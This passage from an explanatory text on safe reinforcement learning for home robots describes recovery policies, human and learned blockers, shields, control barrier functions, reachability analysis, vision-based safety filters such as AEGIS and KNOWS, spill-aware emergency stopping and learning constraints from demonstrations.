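An agent can also learn from records of what has already gone wrong. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses such records to train two components before the robot starts its task: a *safety critic*, which estimates the risk of each action, and a recovery policy, which takes over near danger and brings the robot back to safety. A separate task policy learns only to earn reward.

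The critic's estimate, Q_risk(s, a), is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to a violation, with later violations discounted. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the switching rule is:

- if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε, the robot carries out the proposed action;
- if Q_risk(s, a) > ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.

In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.8 and the risk threshold ε to 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which triggers recovery, while one that is certain to happen in six steps scores about 0.26 and doesn't. A collision with a 40% chance of happening on the next step scores 0.32, so it also triggers recovery.

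The task policy has to learn from steps on which the recovery policy was in control. If the task policy proposes swinging the cup past the vase and the recovery policy backs the robot away, a record of the backward movement doesn't show what the proposal leads to. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore store the proposed action together with what happened, so the task policy learns that proposing the swing makes the robot back away, which usually brings it no closer to its goal. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

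They tested the method on six simulated tasks and on a surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. For each task, the table gives the number of recorded steps they supplied, how many of those steps contained a violation, and the percentage of violations during later learning that occurred when the recovery policy was already in control. Where there are two percentages, the first is for a recovery policy that picks low-risk actions, and the second is for one that plans ahead with a learned model.

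| Task | Violation | Recorded steps | With a violation | Recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Hitting an obstacle | 8,000 | 455 | few or no violations |
| Navigation 2 | Hitting an obstacle | 8,000 | 778 | few or no violations |
| Maze | Hitting a wall | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83%, 86% |
| Maze from camera images | Hitting a wall | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72%, 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a group | Tilting any block by 15° or more | 20,000 | 363 | 95%, 98% |
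| Lifting a block near a moving arm | Tilting a block or hitting the arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55%, 27% |
| Surgical robot arm | Touching an obstacle | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each algorithm by the ratio of completed tasks to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, and about 3 times on the surgical arm. This result supports separating the two policies, because nearly all the competing methods used the same safety critic but trained a single policy to satisfy both goals. A household couldn't use the ratio to predict how many things the robot would break, since the ratio also improves when the robot completes more tasks.

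Recording violations also has a drawback, because the researchers produced them by deliberately steering the surgical arm into obstacles. A supervisor can do this gently and with cheap objects, which is much better than hundreds of uncontrolled accidents, but somebody still has to choose which accidents to stage. Fewer records may be enough. In the block-lifting task, the method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps, which would contain only about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same.

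The last column shows how the method fails. In the ordinary block-lifting task, the critic almost always detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the accident or took over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the robot could call a person instead. But on the surgical arm, the only physical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger each time and the robot would not have called anyone.

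### A four-legged robot that learns on the floor

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a real four-legged robot using two policies. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy takes over when the robot enters a *safety trigger set*, the states in which it is close to falling but can still save itself. The system can detect this from the robot's height and tilt. It then predicts the robot's next states with an approximate model of its motion, and returns control to the learner only if all of them are safe.

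*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes three of the tasks a real robot learned. The robot did not fall while learning to walk with little energy or to walk with its left and right feet close together, but it fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. In total, Yang and colleagues report fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of operation. Across four tasks in simulation, their method caused 48.6% fewer falls on average than the baseline methods, with similar or better rewards.

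In the easy energy-saving task, the recovery policy's share of control fell from 20% to nearly zero as the learner improved. In the hard balancing task, it fell only from about 82.5% to 67.5%, so the recovery policy was still in control most of the time. The robot did improve at balancing, making up to four hops on two legs, compared with one after training in simulation alone. But the low number of falls in this task was mostly due to the recovery policy rescuing the learner, rather than the learner becoming safe.

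This experiment is better evidence than a simulation because a fall could have damaged a real machine. It also relied on the researchers first training the recovery policy, adjusting the trigger set on the real robot while it moved at random, and teaching the balancing task in simulation. The approach assumes that the recovery policy can save the robot from anywhere in the trigger set. Engineers understand quite well how a robot regains its balance, but there may be no recovery policy for a cup that has already started to slip.

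Returning the robot to its starting position is another problem. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), the researchers trained the robot to walk in several directions and chose each next direction to keep it inside the training area. A person had to reset it less than a tenth as often as an earlier system. When the robot fell, it used a hand-designed routine to stand up.

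Interventions can also distort learning. Many algorithms estimate how to improve a policy by assuming that it chose the recorded actions, which is false whenever a recovery policy took over. *SafeExplorer* (2026) corrects the estimate for this and aims to minimize falls instead of allowing them up to a set limit. Its full system still needs a pretrained recovery policy, and someone has to set the size of the safe region for each environment.

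### A person who blocks actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, get the missing knowledge from a person who watches the agent and stops it. Their method has three stages:

1. The person sees each action before the agent carries it out. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. They deliberately set it to block too much rather than too little.
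3. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

They tested this on three Atari games and declared one outcome in each catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. A person watched for 4.5 hours while the game ran slowly, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

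Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate deaths. The character can die in many different situations, and the Blocker had seen only some of them. As the agent learned, it also reached new situations in which the Blocker misclassified fatal actions as safe. Ordinary learning can make such actions more frequent if they earn reward before the character dies, even if the agent isn't deliberately looking for the Blocker's mistakes. A household robot with one catastrophe per 10,000 one-second steps would have one in about 170 deliveries.

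In a comparison, the agent received the same kind of penalty, but nothing blocked its actions after the person left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile, yet the agents never completely stopped causing them. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. After a long period without catastrophes, the agent forgot how bad they were and had to cause more to relearn it. This is a good reason to keep a safeguard running even after the policy appears safe.

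The Blocker can also protect agents it wasn't trained on. In Pong, it prevented every catastrophe by several other agents, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But Pong had the simplest rule of the games, and the results from Road Runner suggest that this protection wouldn't hold when danger takes many forms.

The greatest practical obstacle is human time. Saunders and colleagues conclude that their method would need years of supervision for other Atari games. They mention that an agent may need 100 million steps of training. At one step per second, watching them would take about 28,000 hours, or around 14 years of full-time work. The environment must also be slow enough for a person to react, and the person must be able to prevent the accident at the last moment. All the catastrophes in these tests could be prevented that late, but a robot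 that picks up a tray badly may drop it a minute later, when there may be no action left to block.

More recent robots learn from a person's corrections as well as from the fact that the person intervened. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a person takes over the robot and the algorithm stores the corrected movements as demonstrations. It gives more of this work to a second agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy and learns when to intervene, what to do and when to return control. A person remains available as a last resort.

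### Accidents inside a learned model

A robot could also practise dangerous actions in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model. Its world model takes a camera image and a proposed series of movements, and generates video of what the camera would probably record next. A classifier uses this video to assess whether the task is succeeding, and another network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

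Training starts from a policy that already imitates safe demonstrations. For a given instruction and camera image, the policy generates 16 possible runs, and a world model predicts how each would go, so the robot doesn't move during this training. The algorithm then makes actions from the more successful and less dangerous runs more probable, using a Lagrange multiplier to weigh danger against success.

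The researchers still needed examples of collisions to train the networks to recognize them. For each of four groups of tasks, they used 750 simulated runs with a collision and 750 without. To adapt the system to a real arm, they used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no collision data from the physical robot.

On a simulated benchmark with obstacles close to the target object, SafeDojo completed 64.5% of tasks, and 53.3% without touching an obstacle. The policy it started from completed 39% without contact, and the best competing method completed 45%. Another method that practised in a world model but had no safety constraint also reached 45%, so practice alone may account for part of the gain. When the researchers moved the obstacles to new positions along the robot's path, SafeDojo led by only 49.6% to 49.5%. On a real robot arm, it completed 76% of attempts at five tasks,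 and 70% without contact, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

At the end of training, the average predicted cost in the world model was 0.10, well below the limit of 0.20, but about one in six successful runs on the benchmark still involved contact. The researchers acknowledge that the low predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the limit in use. The limit applies to the average of the 16 highest predicted contact probabilities in a run, not to the number of real collisions. Prediction errors also build up over a long run. The collision labels are yes or no, so the model treats brushing a cushion and striking a glass alike.

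*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* deals with errors in a learned model by generating a set of models, all consistent with the designer's prior knowledge and the data so far. It accepts a policy only if every model predicts that the policy will stay within the safety limit. Suppose the limit is breakages on 0.5% of trips, and three models predict that a new route will cause them on 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.9%. The average is 0.5%, which the limit would allow, but the algorithm rejects the route because the third model might be right. When the best policy would yield too little new information, the algorithm also requires the robot to visit situations it is still uncertain about. Each new observation narrows the range of plausible models, so the robot can gradually do more.

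The guarantee requires at least one model in the set to be close to the truth. If each random model has a probability p of being close enough, the number needed for 95% confidence follows the same formula as the vase test, so p = 0.001 requires about 3,000 models. The bound on p shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables, so the required number of models grows exponentially. The researchers report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover those smaller sets. The proof also assumes that the designer can already name one safe policy.

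Another test of the idea used a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive round an obstacle made of tyres. This version used a group of neural networks and started from recorded drives. In three runs, it improved on the policy it had learned from those drives and stayed within its cost limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction had more costly collisions during training.

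### Starting from behaviour that is already safe

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, ask for the strictest condition, which is that the agent should visit no unsafe states at all during training. They let it learn only from a *behaviour policy* that stays within the safe set, such as an existing controller with some randomness added. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task. The agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action from this safe experience, and its new policy chooses actions in proportion to

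b(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

where b(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a, and τ determines how strongly the new policy favours valuable actions. Suppose the behaviour policy takes a slow safe route 90% of the time and a quicker safe route 10% of the time, with values of 4 and 6. With τ = 0.5, the new policy takes the quicker route on about 86% of trips. A route past the vase that the behaviour policy never takes would have a weight of zero, however attractive its estimated value. (In practice the algorithm gives every action a small positive probability, so "never" becomes "very rarely".)

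The factor b matters because an agent that has seen only safe behaviour has no evidence that other behaviour is dangerous. Ordinary value estimates can be far too high for actions the agent has never tried, so an agent that relied on them might choose the actions its teacher had avoided.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small problems: crossing a 16-square frozen lake with holes in it, and balancing a pole on a cart. On the lake, the agent learned to outperform its behaviour policy without visiting any unsafe states in training. It also balanced the pole well in most settings. But when the cart could take a continuous range of actions and the behaviour policy was learned from recorded data, the agent became too cautious and performed poorly.

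The method therefore shifts most of the difficulty to whoever supplies the behaviour policy. Engineers have had reliable controllers for balancing a pole for decades, but for a task such as carrying tea through a room with a dog in it, they would first have to build a controller whose behaviour is safe yet varied enough to learn from.

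## Checking and correcting actions at run time

The recovery policies and the Blocker step in before a dangerous action reaches the motors. Most of them rely on networks that learned to recognize danger from examples. Engineers can instead calculate which actions are dangerous if they have a model of how the robot moves. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and blocks or changes it before the robot carries it out. It doesn't need to know how the policy chose the action, so it can protect a robot whose policy somebody else trained.

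At every step, the robot goes through the same loop:

1. The policy observes the room and proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. It compares this state with the *safe set*, the states from which some course of action avoids violation from then on.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, the filter substitutes a permitted action, usually the one closest to the proposal.

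The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, because a robot near a vase may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Most of the work in building a filter is therefore finding the safe set.

### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the safe set before the agent starts learning. Their method requires a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified, finite-state model of the environment. They use these to set up a game between the robot and its environment. In each state the environment moves (for example, a dog walks into the hall) and the robot responds. The robot wins if it never enters an unsafe state, and the safe set consists of the states from which it can win whatever the environment does. The resulting filter is called a *shield*.

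Their example is a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge. The same calculation works for a home robot near the top of a staircase. Suppose the hall is divided into squares, the robot moves between 0 and 3 squares per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 per step. It falls if it reaches the stairs.

The algorithm starts with every state in which the robot hasn't fallen and removes the hopeless ones:

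- *First pass.* It removes the states from which every choice leads to a fall on the next step. These are speed 2 or 3 at one square from the stairs, and speed 3 at two squares.
- *Second pass.* It removes speed 3 at three squares. The robot's best choice there is to slow to 2, which takes it to one square from the stairs at speed 2, a state that the first pass removed.
- *Third pass.* It finds nothing more to remove, so the remaining states are the safe set.

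The shield can now look up which actions keep the robot in the safe set. For example, a robot three squares from the stairs at speed 2 must slow to speed 1. If a dog could also bump the robot forward one square, the algorithm would have to remove more states.

Designers can place a shield before the agent, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after the agent, where it replaces unsafe choices. In both positions, Alshiekh and colleagues want it to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if it could lead to a violation. The protection applies from the first episode, however slowly the agent learns. The shield's calculation includes only the parts of the home that the rule depends on, so the staircase shield uses the robot's speed and distance from the stairs but not which cloths are dirty.

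The simplified model must be conservative, meaning it must allow for everything that can happen in the real environment, including the robot's wheels slipping.

A shield of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation happens at a definite moment, such as a rule against wiping a counter with a dirty cloth. It can't enforce the stricter rule that the robot must eventually wash the cloth, because a robot that leaves it in the sink can always wash it later, so the shield never has to step in.

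### Control barrier functions

A real robot's position varies continuously, so a designer may prefer a formula to a grid of squares. A *control barrier function*, h(x), is a number that is positive when the state x is safely inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter keeps h from becoming negative by limiting how fast it can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant the designer chooses. h is allowed to fall quickly when it is large, but not at all when it reaches zero.

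Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 m from the vase and α is 1 per second. Then h is the robot's distance from the vase minus 0.3 m. If the robot drives straight at the vase at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ h. The robot may drive at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the vase, but at only 0.1 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. If it always drives at the highest permitted speed, h shrinks exponentially, so the robot approaches the 0.3 m limit without crossing it.

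The filter looks for the action u that satisfies the condition and is closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from the vase, and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.3 m/s towards it and 0.4 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the vase to 0.1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot curves around the vase instead of stopping.

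These calculations assume that the filter has the vase's current position. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m from the vase and approaching at 0.5 m/s when someone pushes the stand towards it, reducing the distance to 0.4 m. If the robot continues with the old command for another 0.2 s, it travels 0.1 m and uses up the whole margin. Tsai and colleagues therefore argue that safety depends on the total delay between a change in the room and a change in the robot's motion, not just on how often commands are sent. This delay includes the time to process the camera image and the time spent on any actions the robot has already committed to.

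The value of α determines how much delay the robot can tolerate. A robot moving at the highest permitted speed uses up its margin if it holds that speed for 1/α seconds, which is one second when α is 1 and a tenth of a second when α is 10. A large α lets the robot work quickly and close to objects but leaves less time to correct an error.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The barrier calculation also assumed that the robot could change its speed instantly. A heavy robot can't, and some of the speeds that the formula permits may leave it too little room to brake. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* avoids this problem by computing the safe set from the robot's actual dynamics. For each state x, it computes the best margin that the robot can be sure of keeping:

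V(x) = max over the robot's strategies of [ min over disturbances and future times of h ]

The inner part is the smallest margin that ever occurs if everything outside the robot's control goes as badly as the model allows. The outer part maximizes this margin over the robot's strategies. The robot can stay within the limit forever from any state x where V(x) ≥ 0, so these states make up the safe set.

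For a robot driving straight at the vase, the best strategy is to brake as hard as possible. At speed v and with a braking rate of a, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so

V = (distance − 0.3) − v²/(2a)

Suppose the robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² on a dry floor and 0.25 m/s² on a wet one. At 0.8 m from the vase and 0.5 m/s, V is 0.25 m if the floor is known to be dry. If it might be wet, V is 0, so the robot must brake immediately. At 0.4 m and the same speed, V is −0.15 m even on a dry floor. The robot is still outside the 0.3 m limit but can't avoid crossing it.

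This table compares the speeds allowed by the simple barrier with the highest speeds from which the robot can stop in time.

| Distance from vase | Barrier with α = 1 | Can stop on a dry floor | Can stop on a wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.71 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.71 m/s |
| 2.3 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

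Close to the vase, the simple barrier is more cautious than necessary. Beyond 1.3 m, it allows speeds from which the robot couldn't stop in time even on a dry floor. This wouldn't matter for a robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, but a faster one would need a barrier that accounts for its braking distance. The function V does this, so a designer who can compute V can use it as the barrier.

V is rarely as easy to compute as it is here. The usual method divides the range of each state variable into a grid and works backwards from the violations, much as the staircase algorithm did. With 50 grid points per variable, a state with two variables has 2,500 grid points, but one with six has over 15 billion. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables for its joint angles and speeds alone. Designers therefore simplify the model or train a neural network to approximate V. Tsai and colleagues mention learned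 filters that extend the idea to outcomes that are hard to write as a formula, such as an object toppling over. (ShieldVLA, a method for vision-language-action models, uses reachability during training.)

### AEGIS

Defining a barrier requires the obstacle's position, but a vision-language-action model receives only camera images and an instruction. It also requires identifying which objects count as obstacles, since a robot that keeps away from every cup can't pick one up. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *VLSA* with a filter called AEGIS, which they add to an existing model without retraining it.

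AEGIS uses a separate vision-language model to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton, from the instruction and the camera image. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints are used to represent it as a cloud of points in space. AEGIS discards outlying points, fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the rest, and fits another ellipsoid around the robot's gripper. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and α is 10 per second, so an arm approaching the obstacle at 0.2 m/s starts to slow down only in the last 2 cm. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond per step.

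Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks from the LIBERO collection. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 randomised episodes, for a total of 1,600. The policy was π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a collision and the percentage in which the robot completed its task.

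| Group of tasks | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Completed, π0.5 alone | Completed, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Goal | 20.0 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 | 59.8 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 67.5 |

The filter made the robot both safer and better at its tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object the robot was supposed to pick up. A collision didn't end the episode, though, so some completed tasks still included one.

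In the long tasks, however, the filter reduced the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table. The policy may then behave erratically and never get back to its task. Hu and colleagues recommend adding such positions to the training data.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if AEGIS identifies the right obstacle and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, which they attribute mainly to failures of these assumptions. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, or the detector may misplace the right one. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove errors, which could easily cut off the spout of a teapot. The proof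 doesn't cover the rest of the arm, so the elbow can hit something while the gripper stays clear.

### Obstacles that move

AEGIS runs its vision-language model at the start of a task and then treats the obstacle as fixed, so in a home it can miss a cat that later jumps onto the table. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster filter, KNOWS, that updates its record of the obstacles at every step.

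KNOWS identifies the object the robot is trying to reach and treats everything else as an obstacle. It finds the target from inside the policy, without asking another model which objects are in the way. A model such as π0.5 contains many *attention heads*, small parts of the network that weight regions of the image by their relevance to the next action. Park and colleagues recorded all of these heads in four episodes and found a few that consistently gave high weight to the object the robot was about to grasp or the place where it was about to put something. KNOWS takes the best of these heads, adds up its weights over recent camera frames, and adjusts for each object's apparent size so that a large bowl doesn't score higher merely because it fills more of the image. If no object scores clearly higher than the others, KNOWS treats all of them as obstacles, including the target.

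A tracker updates each object's position at every step, but the object's ellipsoid keeps the shape and size measured at the start. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, just fast enough for the robot, which needs a new command every 50 milliseconds. However, it reaches this speed on a workstation with two powerful graphics processors, which a household robot may not carry.

To test the filter, Park and colleagues added a version of SafeLIBERO in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds during the episode, more slowly than the arm. They compared KNOWS with a simplified version of AEGIS that got the obstacle's initial position from the simulator and never updated it. The table shows their results averaged over the four groups of tasks. A "safe success" is a task completed without a collision.

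| Filter | Still obstacles: collisions | Still obstacles: safe successes | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

When the obstacle moved, the filter that assumed a fixed obstacle position was almost useless because it steered the arm around the obstacle's old position. KNOWS had about the same collision rate whether or not obstacles moved.

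These results also show that better perception wouldn't eliminate collisions. AEGIS had collisions in 31% of episodes with still obstacles, and the version given the obstacle's true initial position had them in 21%. The comparison is rough because the two filters differ in other details, but much of the remaining risk seems to have causes other than misplacing the obstacle. One likely source is the arm, since both filters protect only the gripper. Park and colleagues also use a simplified formula for h that they say doesn't formally guarantee separation.

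### When stopping is dangerous

Sometimes no available action satisfies a filter's conditions. KNOWS then commands the arm to stop, but a sudden stop can itself cause an injury if the robot is carrying hot tea.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested this in *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots* with a robot arm carrying an open container of water. Tsai and colleagues report the result from an early version of their paper. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When it accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees.

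A later version of the paper gives somewhat different figures from new tests, all with a tilt limit of 5 degrees. For the ordinary controller, it reports how far the water tilted, not whether any spilled. These are the results for water 100 mm deep and stops at two points in the same movement.

| Controller | First point: time | First point: tilt | Second point: time | Second point: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
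| Ignores the liquid | 0.72 s | 21.3° | 0.69 s | 8.3° |
| Allows for the liquid | 0.98 s | 5.3° | 0.70 s | 5.0° |

At the first point, the gentler stop took about a quarter of a second longer. The arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s, so if it slowed evenly, it would travel roughly 6 cm farther. At the second point, the robot reduced the tilt with almost no increase in stopping time. The extra time and distance needed for a spill-free stop therefore depend on how the arm is moving when the emergency occurs.

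The controller treats the water as a pendulum hanging inside the container. The pendulum's length, which depends on the container's radius and the depth of the water, determines how quickly the surface swings. Twenty times a second, the controller plans the next two seconds of motion to bring the arm to rest as quickly as possible without tilting the water too far relative to the container. It can also tilt the container to follow the water.

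This prediction depends on an accurate pendulum model. When Hynninen and Kyrki set the pendulum's length 50% too long, the arm braked too hard and the tilt rose to 7.7 degrees. When they set it 50% too short, the tilt was only 3.9 degrees, but the arm took 1.07 seconds to stop. They also assume that the water starts level with the container, that the arm can move in any direction while stopping, and that all directions are equally dangerous. In a kitchen, the direction that disturbs the water least may take the arm towards a person.

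Whether a tilt causes a spill depends on how full the container is. This container was 80 mm wide, so if the surface stayed flat, the water at the edge would rise about 16 mm at a tilt of 21.3 degrees and about 4 mm at 5.3 degrees. A robot can brake hard with a half-empty cup but has to start braking earlier with a full one. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a person who steps in front of a robot carrying a full container. The robot's usual stop avoids a collision but throws water at the person. A gentler stop could prevent both, but only if it starts soon enough. They add that dropping an object may hurt someone, and that a robot that freezes mid-movement may fall over.

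A filter's emergency action needs the same kind of check as the actions the policy proposes. For a robot carrying tea, the safe set should contain only states from which the robot can stop without hitting anyone or spilling. This set is smaller than the one for an empty-handed robot, and it shrinks as the cup gets fuller.

### What a guarantee assumes

The proofs behind these filters are usually sound, but their assumptions may not hold in a particular home. Tsai and colleagues assume that the robot still has enough information, time and control to take a safe action, and that no other part of the robot can bypass the filter. The filter cannot block unsafe commands that other software sends directly to the motors.

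The assumption about information is probably the hardest to satisfy. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety boundaries from a four-legged robot's camera images. The remaining failures came from errors in interpreting the situation or placing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. In the lamp example, a barrier on the arm's distance from the pitcher would fail in the same way.

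The model of the robot's motion can be wrong too, but engineers can often allow for this by assuming the worst case. The wet-floor calculation above assumed weak braking, which protects the vase on wet days but slows deliveries on dry ones. This method only works for variations the designer has thought of, and allowing for too many of them leaves the robot hardly able to move.

A filter can react sooner than the policy because it can run much faster. In the tests of KNOWS, π0.5 took 243 milliseconds to produce a group of eight actions, which the robot then carried out over 0.4 seconds. By the last action, the camera image it was based on could be about 0.6 seconds old. A toddler walking at 1 m/s covers 60 cm in that time, but only about 5 cm in the 49 milliseconds that the filter needs. The filter can therefore correct an action that was reasonable when the policy chose it but has since become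 dangerous.

### Training with the filter in place

Engineers can add a filter to a finished policy, as in AEGIS, or train the agent with the filter already running. Training with the filter protects the home during exploration. It also exposes the policy to the situations the filter creates, which may prevent failures like those AEGIS had on long tasks.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends a method of this kind called ATACOM, which changes how the policy's outputs translate into movement rather than correcting bad actions after the policy proposes them. Far from any limit, the outputs work as usual. Near a limit, the same outputs produce smaller movements towards it, but the robot can still move along it. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy, because the constraints are built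 into the available actions.

ATACOM needs a formula for each limit, but a person's shape is hard to express as one. Liu and colleagues use a neural network that estimates the distance from any point to a person's body in its current pose. They trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real robot that brought a cup of water to someone who was looking at a phone. When the person reached across for an orange, the robot moved out of the way and kept the cup upright. The robot must also know or estimate how fast the person is moving, so it could still fail to respond properly to a sudden movement.

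ATACOM stays active after training because an agent trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Suppose the cup-carrying robot is 0.4 m from the vase, and a barrier limits its approach to 0.1 m/s. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.5 m/s to 0.1 m/s and leaves a proposed speed of 0.1 m/s unchanged. The robot moves the same way and earns the same reward in both cases, so the agent has no reason to learn the slower command. Its reliance on the filter may go unnoticed because the robot has no recorded violations. If someone then removes the filter, the robot drives toward the vase at 0.5 m/s and reaches it in 0.8 seconds.

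A designer can discourage this by subtracting a small penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. The agent then has a reason to propose 0.1 m/s itself. The designer again has to choose a penalty weight, but a bad choice does less damage than it would without a filter. If the weight is too low, the filter still prevents the accident during training, and the designer can tell from the number of corrections that the policy isn't ready to run without the filter.

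Catastrophic forgetting, which Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong, is another reason to keep the filter as long as the robot works around people. The robot also needs a plan for when the filter fails. If a camera breaks while the robot is carrying tea, for example, it could slow down gently and hold the cup level until someone takes it.

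## Where the constraints come from

A filter can keep a robot 0.3 m from a vase only if somebody has specified that vases matter, and the training methods also need a person to define the cost. A handwritten list of such costs for a home always has gaps, partly because many dangers come from combinations of objects. Tsai and colleagues point out that a cup of water needs a different path past electronics than an empty cup, and that metal and plastic pose different risks near a microwave. A home with 100 objects contains 4,950 pairs, or 19,800 combinations if each object can be in one of two conditions, such as hot or cold. Even these don't cover accidents like the one with the lamp, the cord and the pitcher, which involved three objects.

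People also leave out constraints that seem obvious. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that nobody has to ask a friend not to break the plates while making toast, so a robot's owner can easily forget to tell the robot.

Other dangers are too unusual to come to mind. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built a safety test from American emergency department records. In one case, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A tidying robot could cause this accident by moving a pill case from a high shelf to a low table, but few designers would list pill cases as a hazard.

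Researchers have tried to fill gaps in the constraints with demonstrations by people who already behave safely, the general knowledge in language and vision models, and a penalty on all side effects.

### Learning from what experts avoid

Suppose a person steers the robot from the counter to the table several times, always going around the vase. The detour takes 60 steps and the route through the vase takes 40, so the person gives up reward on every trip. The most likely explanation is that something on the shorter route is forbidden. *Inverse constraint learning* algorithms apply this reasoning. They compare what experts did with what a reward-maximiser would have done, and treat actions as forbidden if they would have brought more reward but the experts avoided them.

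The algorithm needs the task's reward function to identify which of the avoided actions would have increased the reward. If the person never drove the robot in circles, that isn't evidence about whether circling is safe, since circling gives no reward.

Kim and colleagues set the problem up as a game between a policy and a constraint. Let π_E be the expert's policy, and let J_c(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π under a proposed cost function c. The algorithm repeats three steps:

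1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert, so that J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E).
2. It compares all the policies trained so far with the expert's demonstrations.
3. It picks a new cost function that makes J_c(π) − J_c(π_E) as large as possible on average over those policies, with an extra term that keeps the choice from swinging wildly.

In the first round, the robot drives through the vase. The algorithm then assigns a cost to the squares around the stand because the robot used them and the expert did not. In the next round, the robot might squeeze between the stand and a sleeping dog. The expert avoided those squares too, so the algorithm also assigns them a cost. This continues until the robot can't find a higher-reward route that the expert's behaviour allows.

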